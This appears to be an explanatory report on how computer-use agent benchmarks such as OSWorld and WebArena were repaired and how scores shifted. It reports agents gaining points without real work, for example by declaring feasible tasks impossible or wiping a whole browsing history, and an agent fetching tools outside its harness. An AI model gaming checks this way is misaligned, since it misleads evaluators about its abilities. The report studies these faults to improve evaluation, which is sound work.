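| Replace a website | find event tickets | the task used SeatGeek, which blocked agents | the task uses Ticketek |
| Wait for programs to load | insert a screenshot at the cursor | the setup pressed keys while Writer might still be loading | the setup waits for the document to open |

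Reading the address works because many websites put the details of a search there. The address of a car rental search might contain the airport's code and the pick-up date, for example, and these often stay the same when a redesign moves everything on the page. XLANG Lab also added a function that accepts approximate matches. But sites sometimes change their address formats too, as Apple did with its product comparison page. An address also shows only what the agent asked for, so it may look right even if the site responded with a CAPTCHA instead of results.

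The technique was not applied to every task. When Epoch AI reviewed a later version of the benchmark, the checker for the New York hotel task still relied on the page's structure.

Making a checker more tolerant carries more risk of false acceptances than adding gold answers does. If a checker accepts a range of greens, for example, its author has to decide which shades count as green. For images in PDF files, XLANG Lab used perceptual hashing, which reduces each image to a short code so that similar images get similar codes. The checker can then ignore tiny differences in how two programs draw the same page.

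Some checkers also began to give partial credit. The one for e-books used to multiply the scores of a book's parts and now averages them. Suppose that nine of ten parts are perfect and one scores 0. Multiplying gives

1 × 1 × … × 1 × 0 = 0,

while averaging gives 9/10 = 0.9. The new score describes the agent's work better, but a benchmark's average can then rise without any increase in the number of tasks the agent fully completes.

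When a task uses relative dates, the checker needs a rule for calculating them instead of a stored answer. If an agent receives the Boston car rental task on 5 December 2026, "the 10th to the 11th of next month" means 10 to 11 January 2027, but a month later it means 10 to 11 February. XLANG Lab improved the functions that calculate such dates. A rare error could remain if an attempt starts just before midnight at the end of a month and the checker runs just after, because the checker would then expect dates one month too late.

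A replacement website works only until it also changes or starts blocking agents. XLANG Lab therefore also routed some connections through proxies (intermediary computers with different internet addresses) and gave tasks that require human verification a single fixed address. It was still building imitation web pages when it announced the repair in July 2025.

To deal with slow-loading programs, the team had to change more than the setup instructions. It adjusted the pauses between setup steps for particular types of Amazon machine, and cut the virtual machine's disk image from 50 to 25 gigabytes so that programs would open sooner on first use. It also installed the missing fonts.

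None of these techniques helps when the instruction leaves unclear what the user wants, so the team added details to such instructions, including file formats, exact paths, cell ranges and limits on the methods allowed. A limit such as "using only built-in features" matters most for tasks meant to be infeasible, since an agent might otherwise find a way to do them, as with the VS Code background.

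### Whether most instructions changed

XLANG Lab says that it mainly changed checkers in the July 2025 update. Epoch AI says that the update changed most task instructions, and that the maintainers have changed about another 10% since then. These accounts of the update contradict each other if "instructions" means the wording of the user's request.

The number of reports supports XLANG Lab's account. If each of the 300 reports concerned a different task and led to a change, and most of those changes affected only the checker, then the team reworded fewer than 150 of the 369 instructions, or less than 41%. This calculation isn't conclusive, because one report can cover several tasks.

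The two organisations probably counted different things. The repair added fields to the files that hold the instructions, such as whether a task needs a proxy. The team also moved the benchmark's documents and gold answers from Google Drive to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. This would have changed the download addresses in many task files. Anyone counting altered files could therefore find that most had changed, even if most requests read as before. Epoch AI also words its claim less strictly elsewhere in its review, referring to updates to instructions and checkers together and to fixes to "many benchmark tasks".

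XLANG Lab's account of the wording is therefore more plausible, but the conflict is unresolved because XLANG Lab describes a policy without counting the exceptions, and Epoch AI does not explain how it counted. Comparing only the instruction text before and after the update would resolve it. XLANG Lab's announcement came too early to cover the later 10%, so it does not contradict that figure.

### A Windows benchmark and a web benchmark

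*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* introduced WindowsAgentArena-V2 in 2025, a repaired version of WindowsAgentArena with 141 of the original's tasks in 11 Windows applications. The original did not reset its virtual machine between tasks, so a browser setting changed in one task could carry over to the next. The new version restores a saved snapshot before every task, as OSWorld does, and includes some necessary software that the old snapshot lacked.

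It also uses fixed rules and a language model to check the machine for problems before the agent starts, such as a program that failed to open. If the machine is faulty, the benchmark restarts it up to three times. This reduced the share of bad starts from between 10% and 30%, depending on the hardware, to below 5%. These checks can catch a bad start whatever its cause, while waiting for a program to load prevents only one kind of fault. A 5% failure rate would still affect seven tasks per run.

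One repair made a checker stricter. The task asks the agent to clear the user's YouTube history so that other entries are easier to find, but the old checker gave full marks to an agent that deleted the entire browsing history, including the entries the user was looking for. For a few complex tasks, the researchers had people judge the results. Human judges can assess such tasks more reliably, but another laboratory can't reproduce their verdicts by running a program.

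The most drastic change was to remove every infeasible task, because an agent that completes few feasible tasks can still pass infeasible ones by declaring them impossible. On OSWorld, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba, passed 86.7% of the infeasible tasks but only 4.4% of the feasible ones, so about 26 of its 41 passes came from declaring a task impossible. The researchers' own agent, PC Agent-E, passed 63.3% of the infeasible tasks and 10.9% of the feasible ones. Its lead over Qwen2.5-VL-72B was 6.5 points on the feasible tasks but only 3.8 points overall.

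Removing the tasks stops agents from earning points this way, but the benchmark no longer tests whether an agent can recognise an impossible request. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* presents the removal as temporary and suggests that future checkers examine the agent's reason for giving up.

The business software company ServiceNow repaired WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites, to create WebArena Verified. An agent that cannot complete a task must now report a specific error, such as "not found" or "permission denied", instead of just "N/A". An agent that gives up whenever it is stuck can still guess the right error, but it will sometimes guess wrong.

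According to ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, reviewers manually checked every task, reference answer and checker in the benchmark. They left the websites as they were and changed what the agent must submit. For example, one task asked for the full address of every US international airport within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls. An agent quoted in ServiceNow's *v1.0.0* documentation answered with a long sentence giving one airport's street, town, county, state, postcode and country. A checker that looks for matching text has trouble with such a reply because people write full addresses in many ways. The repaired task asks for the name, state and postcode in separate labelled fields.

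In the documentation's example of the new format, the answer contains two airports, so the old reply was incomplete as well as awkwardly worded. The repaired checker compares each field by type, so it counts "Jan" and "January" as the same month but still marks a missing airport as an error.

XLANG Lab left the instruction alone where it could and made the checker accept more answers, while ServiceNow made the instruction more precise so that the checker could be exact. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* explains that the fixed formats let the company stop using language models as judges. But agents now also need to follow the format, and scores on the new instructions are harder to compare with old ones.

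The agent must also state whether it retrieved information, changed something or only navigated to a page. This prevents false acceptances in which an agent misunderstood a request for information and opened the right page without retrieving anything, but passed because the checker only tested which page was open.

WebArena Verified checks what an agent did on a website by reading a log of the traffic between the browser and the site. The log records each request's address and type and whether the site accepted it, so the checker no longer depends on the page's layout. A researcher who has saved the log and the agent's reply can run a corrected checker on them years later without starting the websites. Every task has a revision number, and each result includes checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters the task data or the checker. Two laboratories can compare these codes to confirm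 that they used the same version.

According to its abstract, *WebArena Verified* audited 812 tasks, and its repairs reduced false rejections by about 11% for the one baseline agent tested. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) later used the repaired benchmark, but not all of the new checkers worked with its agent, which can act through a website's programming interface without opening a browser. The researchers went back to checkers that examine the answer or the website's final state, but kept the clearer instructions. *Web$hell* (2026) used only 789 of the 812 tasks because its researchers could not download the Wikipedia files that the other 23 require.

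### Testing tasks before release

*OSWorld 2.0* describes an attempt to find such faults before anyone published a score. The designers first removed the live internet from the tasks as far as they could. The benchmark has 31 websites that run on its own servers, including imitations of email, banking and team chat services. These sites don't change their layout or block agents unless the designers make them, and every attempt can start from the same messages and account balances. However, the benchmark no longer tests how agents cope with the CAPTCHAs and redesigns of the real web.

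They handled some ambiguity differently, by adding a simulated user, a program that answers from a fixed set of facts. The agent can ask it for details that the task leaves out and only the user would know. If the agent guesses wrongly instead of asking, marking it down is fairer than it would be if the agent had no way to find out.

After a second person had reviewed the idea for a task, it went through three rounds of testing:

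- An AI coding agent wrote unit tests, small programs that run the checker on the expected solutions and confirm that it gives the right scores.
- Two people independently completed the task from start to finish. They checked that the instruction and the machine provided everything necessary, and that the scoring matched the purpose of the task.
- Several leading AI agents attempted the task, and the designers read their trajectories for solutions that nobody had foreseen.

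Any disagreement led to a revision, and the designers removed tasks that stayed ambiguous or impossible.

In the human trials, the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, so two people would need roughly 350 hours in total to each complete all 108 tasks. That is nearly as long as the original OSWorld's four rounds of checks took for 369 tasks. The trials also expose faults that inspection cannot, such as a program that loads too slowly or a login that doesn't work, because these stop a person who tries the task.

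To find false acceptances, the designers reviewed tasks by hand, read the agents' trajectories and had coding agents write tests to see whether an agent could earn points without doing the work. To find false rejections, they looked for correct results that lost points over harmless differences. If a task had a limited range of correct results, they made the checker more flexible. Otherwise they tightened the instruction or dropped the task.

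The trial runs were probably better at exposing undeserved points than false rejections. Even the best agent completes only about a fifth of these tasks, so few trial runs can have produced a complete, correct result for the checker to reject. For the harder tasks, most of the correct results came from the two people and the solutions the coding agent could write. Stronger agents may later find correct methods that nobody tried, as happened with the first OSWorld.

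### Separating a failed test from a failed agent

A task that was tested carefully before release can still run incorrectly in a later attempt. For example, a message that should arrive halfway through may arrive too early, or a screenshot may never reach the agent. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks both the task and each attempt, designed for tasks in which information changes while the agent works. In one such task, an agent books an appointment at a clinic, and the location of a session changes after the agent has seen it.

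Before any agent starts, EnvOS runs scripts through the task. One script follows a correct route to show that the task is possible. Others make the mistake the task is supposed to detect, such as using the old location, and must fail. EnvOS also tests whether the checker can distinguish valid records from damaged ones and from results that are nearly right. It repeats the scripted runs for every version of the task it generates, because a sound template can still produce an impossible booking. If a check cannot run, EnvOS does not approve the task.

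These checks led Kadu and colleagues to cancel an experiment before running a model. They had planned a version of an insurance task in which the agent would see only screenshots, but the page did not fit on the screen in 18 of 144 page checks, and 4 of 404 values were illegible. A model might have failed the task because it could not see the information.

After each attempt, EnvOS checks whether the attempt was valid before judging whether the agent succeeded. If the model's provider had an outage, the researchers can exclude the attempt and replace it under rules they set in advance. If the agent ran out of steps, the attempt counts as a failure. OSWorld doesn't separate invalid attempts from failures, so an agent that runs into a CAPTCHA gets a 0, as does one that picks the wrong hotel.

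Kadu and colleagues also tested EnvOS with deliberately corrupted records. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 designed the cases from the written rules, without seeing the code, and the researchers built them. EnvOS caught 24 of the 26 corrupted records, gave no verdict on the other two, and accepted all ten valid records.

EnvOS did worse when a Gemini agent both designed and built the test cases. It caught 25 of 39 corrupted records but counted 12 as clean, and it rejected 3 of 16 valid ones. A much simpler program that reads the raw logs caught only 4 of the 39. The researchers dispute 19 of the Gemini agent's expected verdicts, so the true error rate may be lower. Still, the gap between the two tests suggests that people overlook the same faults when building test cases as when building the checker. The records EnvOS missed in other tests included one that ended too early.

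During development, the checks exposed 11 defects in EnvOS, seven of them in code that had already scored at least one attempt by a model. The researchers have tried the system on only two kinds of office task, in which agents work through a controlled browser rather than a full desktop. Its checks would need considerable adaptation for a benchmark like OSWorld, where correct results can end up in many programs and files.

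### Checkers written by AI

Writing checkers by hand is slow, so Zhang and colleagues built Veritas, which uses AI agents to write them. Each agent receives the task and the starting state of the computer, but no reference solution or attempts by other agents, so it has to anticipate what correct and incorrect results will look like.

Veritas lists exactly what the finished checker will be able to read, and tells the agent to trust the computer's final state over another agent's account of what it did. For tasks where the checker can read the conversation, it provides a searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance and law. It also gives nine short principles, such as judging outcomes rather than methods, and making each check as loose as possible while still rejecting wrong work.

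After the agent finishes, Veritas tests the checker. If the checker crashes or passes a result known to be wrong, such as an untouched machine, the agent gets one chance to rewrite it.

To evaluate the generated checkers, the researchers compared their verdicts with those of the benchmarks' official checkers. The comparison is useful only if the official verdicts are right, so they first tested the official checkers on results whose correctness they knew. The same method would work for the VLC task. The checker should pass a machine with VLC as the default video player, even if the agent also opened a harmless folder. It should fail an untouched machine, and one where VLC opens only one of the required video formats. Such tests can expose serious gaps. In τ²-bench, a successor to TAU-bench, an agent that did nothing passed the official database check on 24 of 146 customer service tasks.

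The table shows Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, for checkers all written with the language model GLM-5.2. Missing verdicts count as wrong. The seven rival systems were general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of the seven rivals |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
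| Terminal-Bench (text commands) | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| TB-Science (scientific tasks) | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Veritas came first on all four benchmarks, but its lead was modest and depended on the model. With GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's own Codex produced better checkers than Veritas on all three benchmarks where the researchers could compare the two. Removing the principles hurt Veritas most on τ²-bench, where its agreement fell from 0.79 to 0.25 because the agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct work.

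Even with the principles in place, the generated checkers' main weakness was that they were too strict. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, which are correct by design. If a benchmark used these checkers unchanged, even a perfect agent would probably score far below 100%. The official checkers that Zhang and colleagues audited erred more often by accepting wrong work. A generated checker could therefore be useful as a second opinion, with a person reviewing the attempts on which it and the official checker disagree.

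Zhang and colleagues did not test Veritas on desktop benchmarks. Most of the results they tested it on were artificial, such as a correct solution with one file damaged, and they note that real attempts may be harder to judge. Desktop tasks could be harder still, since the people who wrote OSWorld's checkers did not foresee all the correct results.

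## What happens to agents' scores when they are run again

XLANG Lab tested a range of agents on the repaired tasks when it released OSWorld-Verified. Some agents scored nearly eight points higher than before, others scored about the same, and OpenAI's agent scored lower. Repairing the tasks and checkers should have raised scores if the old faults had mostly made them too low. But other things also changed between the two tests, so the differences don't show the effect of the repairs alone.

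### Agents with scores on both versions

In the July 2025 rerun, XLANG Lab tested agents under several step limits on Amazon's cloud computers. Agentic frameworks scored 45% to 61%, the stronger general-purpose models 35% to 44%, and models trained specifically for computer use 25% to 40%. CoACT-1, a framework that can both click and write code, came first with 60.8%. Claude 4 Sonnet was the best single model, with 43.9%.

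Measuring what the repair changed requires scores for the same agents on both the 2024 tasks and the repaired ones. *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025) gives both scores for several agents, including the paper's own, also called GTA1. That agent uses a large model such as OpenAI's o3 to propose actions and a smaller one to find the right spot on the screen. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists the official results with their step limits, dates and numbers of runs.

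The table combines these two sources with three others. OpenAI's *Computer using agent* gives the 38.1% score announced for its agent in January 2025. Steel.dev's leaderboard of computer-use results lists the same agent's score with 50 steps. The original scores of the last three models come from Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (test)*, a collection of published results that omits step limits.

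| Agent | Step limit | OSWorld | OSWorld-Verified | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B with o3 | 50 | 43.4% | 48.6% | +5.2 |
| GTA1-7B with o3 | 100 | 45.2% | 53.1% | +7.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 28.0% | 35.6% | +7.6 |
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 41.4% | 45.8% | +4.4 |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 15 | 22.7% | 24.0% | +1.3 |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 50 | 24.6% | 25.8% | +1.2 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100 | 26.9% | 27.4% | +0.5 |
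| UI-TARS-1.5 | 100 | 42.5% | 41.8% | −0.7 |
| OpenAI's computer-use model | 50 | 32.6% | 31.3% | −1.3 |
| OpenAI's computer-use model | 200, then 100 | 38.1% | 30.5% | −7.6 |
| Seed 1.5-VL | unknown, then 100 | 36.7% | 33.8% | −2.9 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | unknown, then 100 | 8.2% | 10.3% | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | unknown, then 100 | 8.8% | 5.0% | −3.8 |

The UI-TARS-1.5 row may compare two different models. Savarese and colleagues list both scores under that name, but the 41.8% appears in the official results under "UI-TARS-250705", apparently a version from July 2025, with a link to the UI-TARS-2 paper.

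The smaller changes could easily be due to chance. XLANG Lab ran UI-TARS-1.5-7B twice on the repaired tasks with 100 steps, and the reported standard deviation of 2.2 implies that the two scores were 4.4 points apart. Other agents' scores varied less. *OpenCUA* (2025), which introduces a family of open computer-use models, reports three runs for most of its results, typically with a standard deviation of about one point.

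If single runs vary by that much, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points, and about 95% of differences due to chance would be smaller than 2.8 points. By this standard, the gains for GTA1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Agent S2 are too large to be chance, while the UI-TARS models show no clear change. Most entries on the official leaderboard have a standard deviation of 0.0 beside them only because they come from a single run.

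The size of the change also varies between agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored nearly the same on the original tasks, 28.0% and 26.9%, but were eight points apart on the repaired ones. Readers therefore can't convert an old OSWorld score into a new one by adding a fixed number of points.

### Why OpenAI's agent lost points

The size of the fall depends on the step limit. A trader on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, a prediction market, supplies the missing original score for 100 steps, about 36%:

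| Step limit | 15 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, OpenAI's harness | – | 32.6% | about 36% | 38.1% |
| Repaired tasks, XLANG Lab's harness | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% | – |

In the rerun, the agent scored only 1.3 points lower than OpenAI had reported with a limit of 50 steps, but about 5.5 points lower with a limit of 100. OpenAI had found that its agent improved as the limit rose, whereas in the rerun it stopped improving after 50 steps. Stricter checkers would probably have lowered the score at every limit, so the larger gap at 100 steps suggests that the two harnesses handled long attempts differently.

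OpenAI's harness gave the agent a good deal of help. According to OpenAI's technical note, the standing instructions included the passwords for the computer and the email account, and advice to copy and paste text if typing errors were a concern. OpenAI also instructed the agent to stay on any website already open and not to ask for confirmation because the user wouldn't be watching. That last instruction could matter a lot for a model that OpenAI had trained to check with users before important actions, since nobody answers the agent's questions during a benchmark.

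XLANG Lab did not have OpenAI's harness, so it wrote its own harnesses for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It based them on the companies' published examples and on Computer Agent Arena, a platform for comparing computer-use agents, and adjusted them during preliminary tests. These harnesses may have suited Claude better than OpenAI's model.

The model may have changed too. The January score came from the research version behind Operator, OpenAI's product for carrying out tasks in a browser, while the official rerun used "computer-use-preview", the version OpenAI offered to developers. Steel.dev warns against assuming the two versions are identical.

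### Repairs, websites and machines

The repair is a more likely explanation for GTA1's gains. The agent used the same planning model and step limits on both versions. With 100 steps, it gained 7.9 points, or about 29 tasks. Its makers were also still testing on the original benchmark in mid-2025, when website changes had already broken many Chrome tasks.

The date of an agent's original test affects how much a repair can raise its score. Suppose a website changed in April 2025 and XLANG Lab fixed the task in July. An agent that failed the task in May could now pass it and gain a point, while one that had already passed it in January would gain nothing. OpenAI tested its agent in January, so such changes had lowered its original score less.

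Repairs can also lower scores. XLANG Lab describes some of the old checkers as inadequate and others as too strict. Tightening an inadequate checker removes passes that agents didn't deserve. Rewording an instruction can lower scores too, if an agent used to pass by a lucky guess or with a method that the new wording forbids.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score may have fallen for another reason. In the PC Agent-E comparison described earlier, 26 of its 41 passes came from declaring a task infeasible. On OSWorld-Verified it scored 5.0%, or about 18 passes in total, so it must have passed at least eight fewer infeasible tasks there. A harness that encourages a model to keep trying could cause such a drop even if the model were no worse at operating a computer.

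The move to Amazon's cloud could have raised or lowered scores. It removed differences between testers' computers, but websites often screen visitors from cloud data centres more strictly than visitors from a home or university, so some tasks may have become harder despite the new proxies.

Leaving out the eight Google Drive tasks makes a small difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet originally scored 28.0% on 369 tasks. If it failed all eight, its score on the remaining 361 would be 28.6%, so leaving them out could account for at most 0.6 of the 7.6 points it gained.

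### OpenAI's complaint about the checkers

OpenAI had already questioned OSWorld's checkers before the repair. On 23 May 2025, it replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3, and Operator's score on the original OSWorld rose 4.8 points, from 38.1% to 42.9%. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI updates Operator to o3* (2025), OpenAI noted that the real gain could be closer to 20 points, given the limitations of the automated grading.

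If the old score was right, a gain of 20 points would put the new Operator at about 58%. On 369 tasks, that is about 56 more passes than the checkers recorded, so roughly 27% of the agent's 211 recorded failures should have been passes. This rate is higher than the 17.5% Dong and colleagues found on the repaired benchmark, but within the interval around their estimate. Since the original benchmark had more faults, OpenAI's figure is high but possible.

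A 20-point gain becomes harder to believe if the checkers also rejected correct work by the old model. Suppose that 15% of the old model's recorded failures were actually successes. Its corrected score would be 47.4%, so a 20-point gain would put the new model at 67.4%, and about 43% of the new model's recorded failures would have to be successes. That difference can arise if the new model completes more tasks in ways that the checkers' designers didn't expect, but confirming this would require the disputed attempts.

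The official rerun results contain no score for the o3 version of Operator, so they don't test OpenAI's claim. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI kept the GPT-4o version in its service for developers, which would explain why XLANG Lab tested that one. The nearest evidence comes from GTA1, which also relied on o3 and gained 7.9 points from the repair. If the new Operator had gained as much, it would have scored about 51%, 13 points above the old version's original score. That supports the view that the checkers missed some of the new Operator's correct work, though perhaps less than OpenAI suggested.

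### How much a harness can change a score

An agent's score can change considerably even when the tasks and the model stay the same. OpenAI first reported a score of 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built mainly for programming. When it announced GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it revised the older model's score to 74.0%. In a footnote, OpenAI attributed the difference to a new setting that preserves the original resolution of images.

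Resolution matters because the agent has to read small text and click on small targets, and it can miss a button even when it has identified the right one. If a system shrinks a screenshot from 1,920 to 960 pixels across, a 16-pixel-wide icon shrinks to 8 pixels, and a one-pixel error in the smaller image becomes a two-pixel error on the real screen.

GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, so the revision of GPT-5.3-Codex's score also reduced the apparent improvement between the two models from 10.3 points to 1.0.

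The table compares this revision with other changes to the harness or settings on OSWorld-Verified. All the scores except the OpenAI result come from Yutori's copy of the official results and from Steel.dev.

| Model | What changed | Lower score | Higher score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | full-resolution screenshots | 64.7% | 74.0% | 9.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's revised harness | 79.6% | 85.4% | 5.8 |
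| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | official run, then Anthropic's revised harness | 72.1% | 78.5% | 6.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | official run, then a framework that can run code | 72.1% | 81.5% | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | step limit raised from 15 to 100 | 42.9% | 62.9% | 20.0 |
| o3 | a second model to locate buttons | 23.0% | 51.0% | 28.0 |
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | ten attempts to choose from instead of one | 62.6% | 69.9% | 7.3 |

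Anthropic's revised harness fixed a tool for zooming in on part of the screen and let the model write more in each turn. Steel.dev cautions that scores from the revised harness are not directly comparable with older ones.

o3 gained the most of any model in the table because it could plan well but was not trained to control a mouse. Jedi-7B, the second model, turns a description such as "the Save button" into a position on the screen. On its own, o3 scored 23.0%, far below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but with Jedi-7B it beat Claude by 15 points.

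Tools for running code help agents because many tasks need little or no clicking. Epoch AI estimates that an agent can complete about 15% of OSWorld's tasks using only a terminal, and can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts in another 30%. An agent that can run code has the highest score on the official leaderboard in August 2026, 90.2%. An agent that isn't given such tools may still find and use them. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 download software for editing spreadsheets although its harness included no tool for running code.

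A poor match between model and harness can hide nearly all of a model's ability. OpenAI reported 47.3% for GPT-5.2 on OSWorld-Verified, but Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists an internal test from February 2026 in which the same model scored 8.6%. An agent that replied FAIL to every task would score 8.3%. A score as low as 8.6% for such a capable model should make a tester suspect the harness, though its closeness to 8.3% may be a coincidence.

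Testers who use similar settings can get similar results. Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged over four runs with the benchmark's official framework, and the official leaderboard lists 62.9%. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported 85.0% and the leaderboard lists 86.0%. Ordinary variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain differences of six to ten points between tests of the same model.

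### Isolating the effect of a corrected checker

The best way to measure the effect of a checker repair is to start with re-scoring, in which researchers run both the old and the new checker on the results of attempts they have already recorded. Only the checker differs between the two scores, so luck in the agent's performance can't affect the comparison. Researchers can then re-run the agent on the corrected tasks to see how it scores on new attempts.

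A full comparison needs four scores for the same model with the same step limit:

- A is the score of the original attempts under the old checkers.
- B is the score of those same attempts under the new checkers.
- C is the score of new attempts on the repaired tasks with the original harness.
- D is the score of new attempts on the repaired tasks with a new harness.

The total change is then the sum of three parts:

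D − A = (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C).

B − A is the effect of the checkers. C − B reflects the reworded instructions, repaired websites and new machines, and D − C reflects the harness. Chance also affects the last two differences because they involve new attempts. The before-and-after table for OSWorld shows D − A at best, and for OpenAI's model, the step limit or the model itself may also have changed.

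Re-scoring works only for tasks whose instructions stayed the same. If the new instruction specifies a range of cells and the old one didn't, for example, the new checker may reject an old attempt for missing a detail the agent was never given. Researchers should leave such tasks out of B − A and measure their effect by running the agent on them again.

The researchers should also count how many tasks change verdict in each direction. If u tasks change from fail to pass and d change from pass to fail, the score changes by

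(u − d) / N,

where N is the number of tasks. Suppose that a corrected checker turns 40 failures into passes and 12 passes into failures on a benchmark of 361 tasks. The score rises by 7.8 points. It would rise by the same amount if 28 failures became passes and no passes became failures, but the first repair corrected 52 verdicts and the second only 28. A repair that corrects 30 verdicts in each direction leaves the score unchanged even though it has made the benchmark much more accurate.

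When an agent is run again, some verdicts will differ even if nobody has changed anything. OpenCUA-72B averaged 45.0% over three runs on OSWorld-Verified, yet it passed 53.2% of the tasks at least once. It must therefore have passed at least 12% of the tasks (about 44) in some runs and failed them in others, even though the researchers had switched off the randomness in the model's choice of words.

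A simple test, known as McNemar's test, shows whether more tasks changed in one direction than chance would explain:

z = (u − d) / √(u + d).

A z value above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be chance. If 40 tasks changed to passes and 12 to failures after a single re-run, z would be 3.9. If 24 changed to passes and 20 to failures, z would be 0.6, and the rise of 1.1 points could easily be chance. Running each version several times would also show which tasks change verdict consistently.

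To re-score a desktop benchmark with a corrected checker, evaluators may need files and settings from the original runs. Xie and colleagues publish the trajectories of all officially verified runs, which lets other people review the agents' work. But screenshots and actions aren't enough if the checker has to open the finished spreadsheet or read a setting. Saving only the files that the old checker used isn't enough either, because the new one may need others. The safest method is to save the whole virtual machine at the end of each attempt. Otherwise, someone has to replay the agent's actions on a fresh machine, where programs may not respond as they did the first time.

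### How close published reruns come

XLANG Lab reran agents on the repaired tasks in July 2025 and published the new scores, but it published no scores for old attempts under the new checkers. GTA1's scores are the most comparable between versions because the planning model and step limits stayed the same. Its gain still combines the effects of repaired checkers, reworded instructions and possibly different machines, and the published averages don't show how many tasks changed from fail to pass or from pass to fail.

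Anyone can download UI-TARS-72B-DPO, so both tests could use exactly the same model, which is an advantage over results for closed models. It is a weak agent that produces little correct work for a repaired checker to accept, so its small gains of 1.2 and 1.3 points don't show that the repair was minor.

OpenAI's revision for GPT-5.3-Codex comes close to isolating D − C. OpenAI says the difference was in how the model received its screenshots, but it published only the two totals. The experiment described earlier, in which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues clarified the instructions, isolates another part of the change, the effect of wording.

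*WebArena Verified* reports a drop in the rate of false rejections on web tasks, but calculating the change in agents' success rates would require the number of correct attempts. Developers' announcements don't show this change either. OpenAI reports scores of 67.3% for GPT-5.4 and 65.4% for GPT-5.2 on the repaired benchmark, but gives neither model's score on the original. For its earlier computer-use model, it reports 58.1% on the original and no score on the repaired version.

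Re-scoring is more common where results are easier to store. Liu re-scored recorded customer-service conversations, and *UTBoost* ran stronger tests on software fixes that agents had already submitted. For desktop tasks, the nearest equivalent is the review by Cui and colleagues, in which people rather than a corrected checker judged the attempts again. Counting the failures they overturned as successes would raise Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 9.4 points. That is more than any agent in the before-and-after table gained from the July 2025 rerun, and the attempts they reviewed were at tasks XLANG Lab had already repaired.

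## The human baseline and claims of human-level performance

Repairing a benchmark can raise people's scores as well as agents'. But when companies and researchers say that agents have passed human-level performance on OSWorld, they compare agents' scores on the repaired tasks with students' scores on the original ones.

### How Xie and colleagues tested people

Xie and colleagues had computer science students attempt all 369 tasks. The students had basic software skills and had never seen the tasks. According to the paper, they had not used the software before either, though that is very unlikely to be true of Chrome. For each task, the researchers recorded how long the student took and whether the result was correct. The median time was 112 seconds, but many tasks took 15 minutes or more.

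The students completed 72.36% of the tasks. Xie and colleagues also give the students' success rates by application and by the time a task took, and every percentage corresponds to a whole number of tasks:

| Tasks | Completed by the students | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 18 of 24 | 75.0% |
| LibreOffice | 84 of 117 | 71.8% |
| Chrome, VLC and Thunderbird | 55 of 78 | 70.5% |
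| VS Code and GIMP | 36 of 49 | 73.5% |
| Several applications | 74 of 101 | 73.3% |
| **All tasks** | **267 of 369** | **72.4%** |
| Took up to one minute | 90 of 106 | 84.9% |
| Took one to three minutes | 120 of 148 | 81.1% |
| Took more than three minutes | 57 of 115 | 49.6% |

The size of the last group is based on a share of 31.17%. The published share is 30.17%, but this is assumed to be a misprint because the three published shares add up to only 99%.

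Each task appears to have received a single verdict, since the numbers are whole. If one student failed a task that most others would have passed, the task still counted as a human failure.

More than half of the 102 failures came from tasks that took over three minutes. This doesn't prove that those tasks were harder, because a student who is stuck also takes longer. Some failures were the students' own fault. Xie and colleagues observed that people often made careless mistakes in repetitive work, such as copying and pasting in spreadsheets.

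In their section on human performance, Xie and colleagues do not state how many students took part, whether anyone could try a task twice, or whether there was a time limit. They also do not state whether the benchmark's checkers or a person graded the work, and a person could have accepted correct results that a checker would reject.

In the same study, Xie and colleagues also tested people on 100 WebArena tasks under the same conditions, and people succeeded on 88% of them. In the expert review by Lù and colleagues, WebArena's checkers passed only 64 of the 119 agent attempts that the experts considered successful. If the checkers had rejected correct human work at the same rate, even people who completed every task correctly would have scored only about 54%. So either a person graded the human attempts, or people word their answers in ways that the checkers accept more often than agents'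 wording.

Xie and colleagues also corrected faulty tasks during the human study. They do not report whether students then attempted the corrected versions. If students did, the 72.36% baseline already benefits from some repairs.

### The claims built on the 2024 figure

When XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified in July 2025, it reported that the best agent, CoACT-1, had reached 84.4% of human capability. This figure is CoACT-1's score of 60.76% divided by the original estimate of the human score, about 72%. "Capability" is a loose term here, because an agent could complete 84% as many tasks as people do while failing many that people find easy.

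Nobody appears to have published a human success rate for the repaired tasks since then. A later dataset, OSWorld-Human, covers the same tasks, but it compares agents with people on the number of steps and the time taken, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), a test of whether models understand changes on a screen.

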